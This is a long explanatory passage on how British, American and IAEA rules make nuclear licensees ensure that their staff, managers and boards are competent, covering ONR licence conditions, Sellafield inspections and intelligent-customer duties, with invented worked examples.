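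Some of the newcomers may eventually join INPO because insurers refer to its practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

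## The UK requirement for suitably qualified and experienced persons

In Britain, each licensee must have its own system for making sure that people are competent, and ONR checks whether the system works. ONR does not license individuals, not even the engineers at a reactor's controls, and Britain has no equivalent of the NRC's operator examination. Someone who has shown that they are competent for a duty that may affect safety is called a suitably qualified and experienced person, or SQEP. The requirement covers many more posts than the American rules do, including senior managers and directors, but sets no minimum years of experience for any of them.

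### The three licence conditions

Three of the standard licence conditions work together. Condition 36 requires the licensee to identify the roles that affect safety and keep enough people and money to fill them. Condition 10 requires it to train people for those roles, and condition 12 allows only SQEPs to perform them. For example, if a power station relies on diesel generators in an emergency, the licensee must work out how many people it needs to maintain the generators (condition 36), train those people (condition 10), and allow only SQEPs to do the maintenance (condition 12).

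The full text of condition 12 is in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). It has five paragraphs:

1. The licensee must ensure that only SQEPs perform "any duties which may affect the safety of operations", or duties that the licence conditions themselves create. Operations include maintenance, testing and storing radioactive waste, as well as running a reactor.
2. In appropriate cases, the licensee must appoint duly authorised persons (DAPs) to control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety.
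3. ONR may require the licensee to submit any part of its arrangements for approval.
4. The licensee may not change an approved part without ONR's agreement.
5. The licensee must stop anyone from acting as a DAP if ONR notifies it that the person is unfit.

The first paragraph applies to people because of the work they do, whatever their rank or place of work. An engineer who underestimates the height of a flood in a safety case can endanger a plant without ever visiting it. ONR (2024) therefore inspected how Sellafield, a large site in Cumbria that stores and treats nuclear waste, trained the people who write its safety cases and showed that they were SQEPs. Condition 10 is worded more narrowly, because it refers to people "on site", but ONR expects training arrangements to cover every level of the organisation.

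### From role to appointment

Licensees design their own procedures. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), a guide for inspectors, describes what a good one should contain.

The licensee starts by identifying every role that could affect safety, including those of contractors and head-office staff. Analysts then break each role down into tasks. For jobs that involve complex decisions, ONR's guide recommends adding cognitive task analysis, which studies how people reason through a problem. American companies had doubted the value of job analysis for such jobs. For a new type of plant with no operating history, analysts have to rely more on expert judgement, simulation and desk-top exercises.

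The licensee enters these roles on its nuclear baseline, the record of the posts, staffing and competences it needs to manage nuclear safety. One post can contain several roles. Under ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), the licensee has to show that each person has time for all of their roles, after allowing for holidays, training and sickness. The roles must not conflict, so the same person should not both run an activity and oversee it. If the licensee has fewer competent people than the baseline requires, it needs a plan to recruit, move staff or delay work.

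The licensee can also measure a reorganisation against the baseline. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), the industry's own guide, describes the baseline as a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation". By the guide's reasoning, a licensee should assess the risk before cutting an engineering post, as it would before altering safety equipment.

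Next, the licensee defines the competences each role needs, including decision-making and the willingness to challenge others as well as technical knowledge. These must cover both normal operation and the faults and severe accidents in the safety case. For instance, if the safety case assumes that someone will start a backup pump by hand, the licensee must train and test people to do it.

The licensee then compares the candidate with these requirements and provides training where there are gaps. It can waive training for an experienced person, but it still has to test them to the same standard. ONR wants the tests to predict how people will perform on the job, to depend as little as possible on the assessor's opinion, and to give the same result if repeated. Preferably, the assessor should not be the person who taught the candidate. A written exam may show that someone understands heat transfer,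 but it is a poor test of whether they can operate a remote-handling arm.

Competence can also fade, so the licensee must reassess people. It decides how often, taking into account how much a task matters to safety, how rarely people perform it and how easily they forget it.

If a new appointee is not ready for the whole job, the licensee can restrict their duties or supervise them more closely. ONR gives the example of an instrument engineer who may work on most equipment but not yet on guard lines, the circuits that shut a reactor down. Someone who deputises while the usual postholder is on holiday does not need every competence for the post, but must be competent in its main safety duties.

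The United States limits temporary appointments of unqualified middle managers to one year. The British conditions set no such limit, but ONR's *LC 36*, the inspection guide for condition 36, lists prolonged appointments of people who are not SQEPs as a sign that a licensee may be unable or unwilling to pay for safety.

### Duly authorised persons

Duly authorised persons (DAPs) are a smaller group than suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs). They directly control and supervise the operations that matter most to safety. A technician who repairs a backup pump must be a SQEP for that work, while a DAP might decide whether it is safe to take the pump out of service at that moment. The licensee must specify which posts need a DAP, assess each candidate before appointment and keep a register of those it appoints. Each DAP should have a current appointment letter, or its equivalent,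 that states any limits on what they may do.

Condition 26 separately requires the licensee to appoint suitably qualified and experienced persons to control and supervise all operations that may affect safety. Only some of these people need to be duly authorised persons. ONR's *LC 26* (2025) advises licensees not to make too many formal appointments, because doing so could make the most important ones seem less significant.

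ONR can remove a DAP by notifying the licensee in writing that it considers the person unfit. Condition 12 does not define "unfit", and ONR does not have to wait for an accident. But the power applies only to DAPs, so it would not normally cover an engineering director or chief executive, who does not directly control operations. ONR can also use it only after the licensee has appointed the person, and does not normally approve DAPs beforehand.

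The licence gives ONR a wider power over members of the nuclear safety committee, which advises the licensee. Under condition 13, the licensee must send ONR each member's name, qualifications and experience, and must remove any member whose appointment ONR does not agree to, even if ONR has not found the person unfit. The licence conditions therefore give ONR a more direct say over the licensee's safety advisers than over its executives.

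If ONR doubted an executive's competence, it would have to challenge how the licensee had assessed that person. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, so the challenge could have serious consequences. Under condition 36, ONR can also halt a change to the licensee's structure or resources. That power is better suited to reorganisations than to individual appointments, which fall mainly under condition 12.

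### Appointing an engineering director

Suppose a company with one nuclear power station needs a new engineering director. It analyses the post and finds four roles that affect safety. The steps in this invented example follow ONR's guidance.

| Role | Possible failure | Competence needed | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving changes to the plant's design | Allows a change that weakens backup cooling | Knowledge of the safety case and reactor faults | Review a proposed change that contains a hidden error |
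| Specifying and accepting contractors' work | Accepts a wrong calculation | Enough engineering knowledge to question specialists | Question a contractor's report in front of a panel |
| Managing the engineering staff | Loses the only expert on the reactor vessel | Leadership and workforce planning | Interview, and evidence from earlier posts |
| Advising during an emergency | Gives bad advice when instruments fail | Knowledge of severe accidents, and judgement under stress | Take part in an emergency exercise |

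The previous director also chaired the independent review of design changes. The company notices that the director would be reviewing their own approvals, so it gives the job of chairing the review to someone else before adding the director's post to the baseline.

The best candidate has spent twenty years as an engineer at an oil refinery but has never worked at a nuclear site. An American plant following the 1971 standard could not make this person plant manager, because the standard requires three years of nuclear experience for that post. The British company has no such rule. It finds that the candidate manages staff and contractors well but knows little about reactor faults or the station's safety case. It arranges for the candidate to study the safety case with the engineers who wrote it and to watch crews deal with faults on the simulator. It waives the course on managing contractors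 but still requires the test.

A panel then assesses the candidate. The company puts an outside nuclear engineer on the panel because its own engineers might be reluctant to fail their future boss. The candidate passes in three roles but misses the hidden error in the design change.

The company could reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. Under a restricted appointment, the director could run the department while the chief design engineer approved changes that affect safety. This would work only if the chief design engineer could refuse a change that the director wanted. The company would record the restriction, arrange more training and set a date for another assessment.

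The director is not a DAP, and ONR does not have to approve the appointment. However, the appointment changes what the executive team knows about nuclear engineering, so the company should also assess it as an organisational change under condition 36. An inspector could later ask for the role analysis, the panel's findings and the reasons for the restriction.

### What inspectors check

Under ONR's inspection guide *Licence Condition 12*, revised in January 2026, inspectors look first at the licensee's written arrangements. They check that the licensee has a formal way of identifying SQEP and DAP roles, that these roles appear on the nuclear baseline, and that there are rules for contractors and for people who are not yet fully competent. The licensee must also be able to withdraw an appointment.

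Inspectors then find out whether the licensee follows these arrangements. They may choose several people and check that their training and assessments are up to date, their appointments are valid and someone is managing any restrictions. They can ask the licensee to show how it decided that a person was a SQEP before that person started work.

Inspectors may also walk round the plant with SQEPs and DAPs, ask them to explain their jobs and compare the answers with the written role descriptions. This is a little like the walk-through in an NRC operating test, but the inspector does not pass or fail the person and instead treats a poor answer as evidence about the licensee's assessment of them.

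ONR recommends inspecting conditions 10 and 12 together. Its *Licence Condition 10*, also revised in January 2026, advises inspectors to examine the analysis behind a training course and to check whether supervisors can quickly confirm that a worker's training is current. Inspectors also ask what happens to people who repeatedly fail. For condition 36, inspectors speak to directors and executives as well as to managers and workers. They should check that people can realistically do their work, because an organisation chart with every post filled does not prove this.

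These guides are not mandatory checklists, and ONR chooses what to inspect according to risk. ONR is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles, which much of its competence guidance is based on. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The revision could change what inspectors look for, but it does not itself change the licence conditions.

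### Two inspections at Sellafield

Sellafield's recent record shows why ONR looks beyond written arrangements. In 2024, ONR was content with the company's definitions of competence, SQEPs and DAPs, and rated its company-wide arrangements for condition 12 Green (ONR, 2024).

In June 2025, inspectors visited Sellafield's Floc Retrieval Plant, which was preparing for a new stage of work on radioactive sludge. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) rated the plant Amber on conditions 10, 12 and 36 because of significant shortfalls. The company could not show that the plant's workers were SQEPs or that it understood and controlled how the plant was run. Inspectors also found weaknesses in how it had established the workers' roles and responsibilities. People had already raised concerns about a shortage of SQEPs and poor succession planning, but the company had not dealt with them adequately. Staff had not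 asked enough questions about a leak.

ONR sent an enforcement letter and opened a formal issue to track the corrections. Condition 12 requires the licensee to show that people are competent, so missing evidence is a problem even if they do their jobs well. ONR did not find that each worker was incompetent. The plant had fallen short of Sellafield's own arrangements, which suggests that the weakness lay in applying them. ONR had already found such a problem elsewhere at the site in November 2023, when it rated Spent Fuel Services Amber on condition 36 (ONR, 2023).

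The second inspection, in February 2026, concerned DAPs whom Sellafield had recruited from outside the nuclear industry. The company had usually promoted experienced operators to these posts. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2026), the company could not produce the analysis behind its DAP training and had not reviewed whether newcomers needed different training. It relied mainly on the panel that assesses candidates before appointment.

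The inspector found that the panel covered the expected knowledge and skills, had no concerns about the competence of the people interviewed, and gave a Green rating for both conditions 10 and 12. But the inspector credited this mainly to staff at one facility, an old fuel storage pond, who had trained and mentored the recruits, rather than to a systematic approach by the company. Sellafield said it had no plans to recruit more DAPs this way, and ONR opened a less serious issue to follow the company's work on the missing analysis.

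The Green rating is defensible because there was evidence that these recruits were competent. The rating also depended on good local mentoring, which might not be available at the next facility. Without a current analysis of the job, Sellafield could not be sure that its panel was asking about everything a newcomer needed to know.

### A test that the licensee designs

The main advantage of the British approach is that a company can test people for the job they will do. A common examination for engineering directors would probably have to leave out most of the faults and weaknesses of a particular plant. The approach also covers posts for which no examination exists, and it can take account of a person's attitude and knowledge, neither of which is measured by a minimum number of years. The refinery engineer in the example could become a good director, and the company would know which decisions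 they should not make until then.

The licensee both sets the standard and decides who has met it, so a company that is short of engineers has a reason to lower the standard or accept a weak candidate. ONR may not notice, because it sees only a sample of people and records. There is no national pass mark, so being a SQEP at one site does not prove that someone would qualify for a similar job at another.

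Senior posts are the hardest to assess, because a director may have to decide whether to close a plant only once in ten years. Exercises help, but people may behave differently when the money and the consequences are real. The assessors may also work for the candidate. ONR prefers assessors who did not train the candidate, but a subordinate who took no part in the training could still be afraid to fail their boss.

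Outside reviewers can help check how a station trains and qualifies its staff. At the British government's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent a team of experts to the Heysham 2 power station in Lancashire in October 2023. The team reviewed training and qualification, among other subjects. The IAEA's *OSART Follow-Up Mission to Heysham 2 NPP* covers a return visit in January 2026. Such a team can compare a station's methods with practice abroad, but it visits too rarely to check each new appointment.

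## What the UK regulator expects of a licensee board

ONR expects the directors of a British nuclear company to understand their plant's risks well enough to question the people who manage those risks. The directors do not need individual licences, and ONR does not approve them by name. Much of this expectation rests on the idea that a licensee must be an intelligent customer, which means that it can specify, question and accept safety work done by contractors. ONR applies the term to the whole company and, ultimately, to its board.

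### Dounreay and the outsourcing of the 1990s

In the 1990s, British nuclear organisations cut their staff and contracted out more of their work. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which ran the government's research sites, lost many of its scientists and engineers in 1996, when the government privatised UKAEA's commercial arm as AEA Technology. UKAEA kept the sites and the responsibility for their safety. At Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, it had to clean up closed reactors and old radioactive waste, and it relied on contractors for much of the work.

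In May 1998 a digger at Dounreay cut a power cable, and the part of the site that handled nuclear fuel lost its normal electricity supply for 16 hours. ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, audited the site with Scotland's environmental regulator the next month. They made 143 recommendations and concluded that years of reorganisation had weakened UKAEA's management and technical base so much that it was badly placed to decommission the site. UKAEA had too few people who could tell whether an engineering study it bought was right.

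In 1999 the inspectorate raised similar concerns about staff cuts at British Energy, which had taken over the country's newer reactors at privatisation. The inspectorate added condition 36 to nuclear licences around the same time, so it could control reorganisations that might affect safety.

The same problem has occurred in other countries and industries. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) lists other cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to trouble. They include the construction of new reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Outsourcing is not unsafe in itself. A firm that studies ageing steel at ten plants may well know more about it than any one plant's engineers, but the plant still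 needs someone who can judge the quality of the firm's work.

### What an intelligent customer can do

ONR's definition has five parts. The table applies them to an invented case in which a power station replaces its backup generators.

| What the licensee must be able to do | In this case |
|---|---|
| Understand where and when work is needed | Notice from test records that the old generators are getting slower to start |
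| Specify the work | State how much power the new ones must supply, how quickly, and after how strong an earthquake |
| Understand and set suitable standards | Choose the design codes and the tests that the supplier must pass |
| Supervise and control the work | Send an engineer to the factory, and stop production if the welds are poor |
| Review, evaluate and accept the work | Compare the results with the safety case before relying on the generators |

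The first ability is easy to overlook because a company can lack it without ever dealing with a bad contractor. For example, its staff might not notice that the generators are wearing out, and so never place an order.

Inspectors test these abilities on real contracts. They may ask the licensee how it wrote the specification, how it judged the bids, why it chose that contractor and how it decided the finished work was good enough. The contractor's staff must be as well qualified as the licensee's own would be for the same job, even if they work in another country. The licensee may match the amount of checking to the risk, so a new office roof needs less than a new generator. It should also have a written "make or buy" policy on which work to do itself and which to contract out. Cost may influence that choice, but it should not outweigh safety.

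A licensee can buy a safety case from a contractor, but it must be able to confirm that the contractor is competent, used a suitable method, and relied on correct data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it. ONR expects the licensee to lead the presentation of the argument, though not to be capable of doing the detailed analysis itself. A licensee does not meet this expectation if only the contractor can explain to an inspector why the reactor would survive a flood, even if the explanation is good.

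ONR uses the term only for contracted work. But a board is in much the same position even when the company's own engineers write the safety case, because it relies on work that most of its members could not have done. Directors need the same skills to judge their own staff's argument as the company needs to judge a contractor's.

### Core safety capability and the design authority

A company can only be an intelligent customer if it keeps enough knowledge of its own. ONR uses the term "core safety capability" for the minimum knowledge, experience and resources that a licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. This capability includes technical staff, operators and managers, and is part of the nuclear baseline, the record of the posts and skills the company needs.

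One part of the core is the design authority, the group responsible for knowing why the plant is designed as it is and for keeping the design safe as the plant changes. For example, a maintenance team might want to replace an obsolete valve with a modern one that closes faster. The new valve may be better made, but its faster closing could send a pressure wave down the pipe that the original designers had taken care to avoid. The design authority should know this and be able to refuse the change.

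ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) sets out how much power the group should have. The group must be independent of the people who operate the plant, and its head must report to the board, either directly or through an executive director. It can approve or reject design changes, but it can only recommend that operations change or stop, so someone more senior has to be willing to act on its advice. The safety case should normally belong to the operations staff, who have to work within it every day.

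The original designer often knows more than the licensee about particular parts of the plant. In that case the licensee can contract the designer to maintain that knowledge and advise on it, and ONR then calls the firm a responsible designer. The design authority must still understand the firm's advice and what it means for the rest of the plant. Because a reactor may well outlast the firm that designed it, the design authority also needs a plan in case the firm goes bankrupt or another company buys it.

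ONR prefers licensees to employ their core staff directly. But a parent company may lend people, provided it cannot recall them without arrangements to replace their knowledge. The core may also include "embedded contractors", who go through the licensee's own training and competence checks and work under its procedures. They may act as intelligent customers, so one contractor may judge another's work. ONR asks the licensee to justify the balance between employees and others, but sets no minimum share of employees. A company could therefore move gradually back towards Dounreay's position through contracts that each seem reasonable, unless somebody monitors its overall reliance on contractors.

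ONR gives that job to the board. Directors should monitor the size of the core and make sure that decisions about it are seriously challenged. They should also be actively involved when managers propose to outsource an important activity or cut the core significantly.

### The "ultimate" intelligent customer

ONR calls the licensee board the "ultimate" intelligent customer for work done on the company's behalf at the site. The board should own the policy on using contractors and make sure someone monitors whether the contractors' work is effective. ONR also looks for evidence that directors have had suitable training for this role, but it does not prescribe a course, a length or a test.

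A director needs more than training in how to buy and judge safety work. ONR's *Safety leadership* covers how leaders at every level should behave. ONR expects licensees to consider people's safety behaviour when selecting and promoting leaders, and to assess leaders' behaviour periodically, taking account of the views of the people they lead. At Davis-Besse, where managers accepted years of unexplained cleaning, their staff might have described the problem quite accurately.

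ONR's main guide for licence applicants has become less clear about how far the licence conditions bind directors personally. In the 2021 edition, ONR stated that conditions 12 and 36 apply throughout the organisation, "up to and including the executive team and Board". The passages on boards and organisational capability in the April 2026 edition do not repeat that sentence, but they refer applicants to *Corporate Governance for Safety* (Stenhoff, 2023), a separate guide by one of ONR's principal inspectors. Under that guide, a licensee should be clear about how its arrangements for conditions 10 and 12 apply to board members. The expectation therefore appears to survive, but in a document that fewer people are likely to read and that was due for review in February 2026. Condition 12 covers anyone whose duties may affect the safety of operations, so a director who can close the plant or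 cut its budget would be hard to exclude.

It is less clear what would make a director suitably qualified. A finance director does not need to understand reactor physics, and a board made up only of reactor physicists would probably manage money badly. ONR looks at the mix of expertise on the board. The board as a whole must understand the risks, and each director must be able to contribute.

### Composition and the parent company

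Most British licensees are private companies, and many belong to larger groups. Stenhoff therefore organised the guide around the Wates Principles, a voluntary British code for large private companies, though boards may follow another code. ONR wrote the guide because accidents abroad and incidents in Britain had shown that experienced, otherwise competent directors can be distracted from their company's most serious hazards.

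A licensee board should have a suitable mix of executive directors, who manage the company, and non-executive directors, who do not. It should consider appointing independent non-executives and keeping the roles of chair and chief executive separate. Inspectors ask how the company considered safety when choosing its directors and how those directors keep their knowledge up to date. ONR does not require a specific number of directors or share of engineers.

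Inspectors also look at how managers are paid. If a bonus depends on a low number of reported incidents, managers can earn it by making the plant safer or by reporting less. Inspectors ask whether the board considered such effects when it designed the bonus, and how it balances safety against finishing projects on time.

The rules on parent companies protect the board's freedom to act on what it learns. A parent may set strategy and watch performance, but it should not:

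- take over day-to-day control of the plant;
- withhold the money the licensee needs for safety, including decommissioning;
- fill the board with its own representatives;
- move skilled people elsewhere in the group without an agreed alternative.

Above all, the licensee must be able to shut the plant down "without recourse to the parent company". The 2021 licensing guide set out these limits in full. The main text of the 2026 edition keeps the general principle that the licensee must be the site's "controlling mind". Stenhoff's guide still has the details.

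The authority to shut down is only useful if directors feel able to use it. A parent company that cannot forbid a shutdown may still be able to replace the directors who ordered one. ONR would have a chance to notice, because a significant change in the board's membership can prompt it to inspect how the licensee is governed. Otherwise, these inspections normally happen at most once every five years.

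When inspectors do review a board, they read its papers and agendas, interview directors and sit in on a meeting, though the company may let them attend only for the safety items. They can take enforcement action over legal shortfalls, but more often they give the board advice. An observed meeting may not be typical, since directors are likely to ask more questions about safety while an inspector is in the room. Papers from earlier meetings are probably better evidence.

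### Advice and internal challenge

Directors depend on others to tell them what is happening at the plant. At Peach Bottom in the 1980s, most of Philadelphia Electric's directors heard about INPO's warnings only through the chief executive, whose own performance was part of the problem. British licensees are supposed to give their boards several sources of information besides the chief executive.

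Licence condition 13 requires the licensee to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer nuclear safety matters to it for advice. At least one member independent of the licensee's operations must attend every meeting. The board remains responsible for the decisions.

The industry uses the term "internal regulator" for a group inside a company that inspects the company's plants and questions its decisions. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) distinguishes such challenge from advice. An adviser may help an engineer design a modification, but anyone who challenges it must have had no part in developing it and no stake in the result. Internal regulators should be free to examine any part of the company, including the board, and to advise managers to stop work. If managers decide not to act on an internal regulator's formal letter of concern, they should record their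 reasons.

That record could matter a great deal to a board. Suppose the internal regulator has warned three times that too few engineers maintain the backup generators, and managers have replied each time that they are recruiting. Each reply would sound reasonable on its own, but a director who saw all three together would have good reason to ask why no new engineers had started work.

The internal regulator reports to the most senior director or officer for nuclear safety and reaches the board through that person, who might be suppressing bad news. ONR partly covers this weakness by expecting non-executive directors to be able to commission their own independent advice, though they still have to suspect a problem first. Ideally, the board also has a dedicated safety director who is effective at challenging the other directors.

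### Directors' criminal liability

A director who ignores these expectations can be prosecuted. Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allows courts to convict directors for consent, connivance or neglect, and the Energy Act 2013, which established ONR, has an equivalent provision. The penalties include fines and, in some cases, prison. A court can also disqualify a convicted director without further investigation or evidence.

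According to ONR, the courts have confirmed that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by organising the business so that they never hear the facts that would oblige them to act. A chair who told staff to keep bad safety news out of the board papers would therefore be taking a personal legal risk.

A company commits corporate manslaughter when someone dies because of a gross breach of its duty of care and the failings of senior management were a substantial part of that breach. The company is the defendant, but an individual director could face a separate charge of gross negligence manslaughter.

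In principle, prosecutors can act before an accident, because breaking a licence condition is already an offence. But they must show that the company committed an offence and then connect it to a particular director, which is easier for a safety director who signed a document than for a non-executive who sat through a presentation. The law punishes neglect but does not test competence, so a diligent director who misunderstood a safety case might well endanger the plant without committing a crime.

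### A contractor's safety case for a longer life

Suppose a company wants to run an ageing gas-cooled reactor for five years past its planned closure. The core is a stack of graphite bricks with channels through it, and control rods drop into some of these channels to shut the reactor down. Years of radiation crack the bricks. If too many crack, an earthquake might shift them enough to jam the rods. The company hires the reactor's original designer to write the safety case, and the board receives it for approval. Real cases involve many more variables than this example.

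The contractor estimates that 600 bricks have cracked so far and forecasts another 80 a year, which would make 1,000 after five years. In its computer model, the rods still drop freely with 1,400 cracked bricks. The contractor concludes that the reactor would be safe for all five years, with 400 bricks to spare.

A director who knows nothing about graphite can still ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. If the bricks cracked twice as fast, at 160 a year, the total would reach 1,400 after five years, leaving no margin. The head of the design authority then tells the board that the rate has already doubled in the past three years, from 40 a year to 80. The company has inspected only a tenth of the channels. Even if the model is excellent, the decision depends mostly on a cracking rate that nobody knows well.

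| The board must be able to ask | It may leave to specialists |
|---|---|
| Which assumption matters most, and what would show that it was wrong? | Modelling how a brick cracks |
| What has nobody inspected, and why not? | Choosing the cameras and the sample of channels |
| Who in our own company has checked this, and did anyone disagree? | Repeating the calculations |
| At what point would we shut the reactor down? | Working out how many cracked bricks the rods can tolerate |
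| What else could we do to reduce the risk, and what would it cost? | Designing a second way to shut the reactor down |
| Does anyone who wrote or checked this gain if we approve it? | Carrying out the independent technical review |

The directors should ask the company's own engineers these questions before they ask the contractor. The operations managers will own the safety case, so they should be able to explain it. The design authority should say whether it accepts the contractor's work, and the nuclear safety committee and the internal regulator should give their views separately. If they all agree, the board should find out whether they reached their conclusions independently or all relied on the contractor's report.

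In this example, the board approves two years instead of five. Even at 160 a year, only 920 bricks would have cracked after two years. The board orders a wider inspection after the first year and decides in advance that the reactor will stay shut if the count is above 760, the number expected at the doubled rate. The parent company objects to the lost income, because it has already sold the reactor's electricity for the full five years, but it is not allowed to overrule a decision to keep the reactor shut. ONR could still reject the safety case or ask for more evidence.

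The directors needed to notice that a precise calculation depended on an uncertain forecast, which they could do without checking the model. They also needed a design authority that would point this out to them. A board without one might have approved the full five years after reading the same document.

### Simpler safety cases and smaller licensees in 2026

The contractor's report in this example made one claim about one part of a reactor, whereas a full safety case covers the whole plant. For years, critics have complained that safety cases are too long and complicated for the people who are supposed to use them. In November 2025, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister published a review of nuclear regulation. It called for a fundamental reset of how companies develop safety cases, to remove duplication and make them simpler. In its plan for 2026-27, ONR uses the phrase "radical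 reset" for the regulatory reform that the review points to.

ONR has since replaced two of its guides for inspectors with a single one, TAG-001. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR explained that it wants safety cases to return to their original purpose as practical documents that licensees use to run their plants safely, rather than documents that companies produce "primarily to satisfy regulatory process". ONR also planned to build this approach into its update of the Safety Assessment Principles later in 2026.

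The complaint is largely justified. A shift manager cannot use a safety case during a fault if the relevant limit is hard to find, and a director cannot question an argument buried in hundreds of pages of calculations. Large safety exercises can also fail badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A contractor had written a safety case for the aircraft not long before, but it missed the danger. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to act as an intelligent customer and recommended that safety cases be concise and easy to understand.

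But the documents are long partly because nuclear plants are complicated. The evidence that a reactor can survive an earthquake has to exist somewhere, even if it is not in the main document. A short summary can also omit the most important assumption. In the graphite example, a one-page version might report a margin of 400 bricks but not that the rate had recently doubled. A better short version would put the rate on the first page and the calculations in an appendix.

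Changing the guidance may not change what companies write. They add material partly because a rejected safety case can delay a project, while an overlong one only costs money. Directors who worry about prosecution may also want every possible check documented. ONR will have to show through its decisions that it accepts shorter documents. There is also some risk that companies will write too little, because the government wants new reactors built faster and more cheaply, and a company could use simplicity as an excuse for leaving out analysis it had not done.

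In its April 2026 licensing guide, ONR recognises that a research reactor or another small, lower-risk site may not have enough people to fill every specialist role, and it will accept flexible staffing and more outside technical help. Companies that run the same type of reactor can share expertise, and a licensee may supplement its own design authority with help from the reactor's supplier. In each case, the licensee still makes the final decisions about the design and must be able to judge the help it receives.

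This allowance is sensible for a site where even the worst accident would do limited harm, since a company with thirty employees cannot keep a specialist in every subject. It is harder to justify for a small company with a powerful reactor, and the guide ties it to low risk as well as small size. The supplier also has a commercial interest in its own design, so it may be slow to tell customers about a design fault.

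Small licensees will also depend more on their directors. At a large company, the design authority, the internal regulator and the nuclear safety committee can each catch a weak safety case before it reaches the board. At a small one, the few people who fill those roles may have helped to write the safety case, so the best independent check may be a non-executive director who reads the summary and asks what it leaves out.

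## International standards for managers, and countries that approve them by name

A country that builds its first nuclear plant can take its rules for managers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's standards, like the British and American rules, leave the licensee to decide whether its plant manager is competent. In Finland and Germany, a public authority also judges the individual. The Finnish regulator must approve the manager responsible for a reactor before the licensee can appoint them.

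### The IAEA's standards and their legal force

The IAEA's safety standards have three layers. The Safety Fundamentals contain broad principles, one of which calls for effective leadership and management wherever work creates radiation risks. The Safety Requirements use "shall" to specify what organisations must do to follow those principles. The Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements, using "should", and an organisation may choose an equivalent method instead. The agency also publishes technical documents, or TECDOCs, which describe good practice but are not part of the standards.

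None of these documents binds a state by itself. The IAEA's standards are mandatory only for its own operations and those it assists, according to its safety guide SSG-75, *Recruitment, Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022). Most member states have nevertheless adopted them for use in their national regulations.

### What the requirements ask of senior managers

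The main requirements on management are in the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2. They apply to regulators as well as licensees. Senior managers must set up a management system that puts safety first, provide enough people and money for it, and keep improving it. They must decide which skills the organisation has to keep in-house, which must include leadership at every level of management. They must foster a strong safety culture and commission regular assessments of it.

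These assessments must cover leadership as well as culture, and some must be independent. GSR Part 2 therefore calls for licensees to examine leadership, which the NRC has declined to examine itself. The weakness is that senior managers commission the assessments, so a chief executive who thinks all the trouble lies at the plant may hire a consultant to study only the plant.

SSR-2/2, which sets requirements for operating a power plant, is more specific about staff. The licensee must have "competent managers and sufficient qualified personnel". Only suitably qualified and competent people may carry out activities that can affect safety, which is close to the British SQEP rule. SSR-2/2 also requires a long-term staffing plan and makes the licensee's managers responsible for the competence of the plant's staff. Each country decides which operating posts need a formal authorisation or a licence.

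In 2026 the IAEA issued a new guide on how to meet GSR Part 2, according to Certifico's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026). The requirements in GSR Part 2 have not changed since 2016, and a late draft of the guide, IAEA (2025), still relied on them, so senior managers have new guidance on the same duties.

### SSG-75 on plant managers

SSG-75 turns the general requirement for competent managers into recommendations about education, experience, training and authorisation. Plant managers should have a background in engineering, reactor physics or nuclear technology, and some education in administration and managing people. They should normally have a degree, though a country's rules may allow experience and training instead.

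The guide also gives typical lengths of experience, which individual countries may change:

| Post | Usual experience | Minimum within that period |
|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | At least 10 to 15 years, and never less than five, in several areas such as operations, maintenance and technical support | None given |
| Head of operations | At least five to eight years | Two to three years at nuclear plants, including six months at the same site or a similar one |
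| Shift supervisor | At least four to six years | Two to three years at an operating plant, including one year at the same site or a similar one |
| Control room operator | At least three to four years | Two years at a nuclear plant, including six months at the same site or a similar one |

The IAEA considers these numbers less important than the quality of the experience, the competence of the organisation where the person gained it, and how much responsibility they held. This partly answers the objection that years are a rough measure of competence. It also makes the guidance harder to enforce, because someone has to judge how well the previous employer was run.

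When choosing managers, a licensee should look for a record of cautious decisions that improved safety, as well as leadership skills and knowledge of plant operations. A group of experienced staff who understand the post should recommend the candidate. New managers should learn to put safety ahead of production, and those with emergency duties need training for severe accidents, including how to estimate damage to the core and predict what will go wrong next.

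The licensee should authorise the plant manager in writing after assessing them against documented criteria. The heads of operations and maintenance should be authorised similarly. Licensees typically review an authorisation every two to three years, and may withdraw it if the person no longer meets the criteria. They should reassess anyone who is authorised before that person moves to another plant. Britain's duly authorised persons (DAPs) are appointed in a comparable way, but they don't usually include plant managers.

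The American maintenance manager described earlier, who has an engineering degree and sixteen years' experience, would find this guide more demanding than the 1971 US standard. Sixteen years is long enough, but all of it is in maintenance, so the licensee would probably want the candidate to spend some time in operations or technical support first.

SSG-75 is written for plant staff and does not set qualifications for directors. It makes the licensee responsible for its people's competence even if another body has certified them, so a Finnish or Canadian company cannot rely on the regulator's approval alone.

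### Choosing and assessing managers under TECDOC-1024

The IAEA's fullest account of how to choose a plant manager is a much older report, *Selection, competency development and assessment of nuclear power plant managers* (TECDOC-1024, 1998). It drew on methods that companies in the United States, Britain, France and Canada were already using. Many plants had promoted people for their technical skill and expected them to learn management on the job. The agency thought this was no longer enough, because competition was forcing managers to cut costs while keeping the plant safe.

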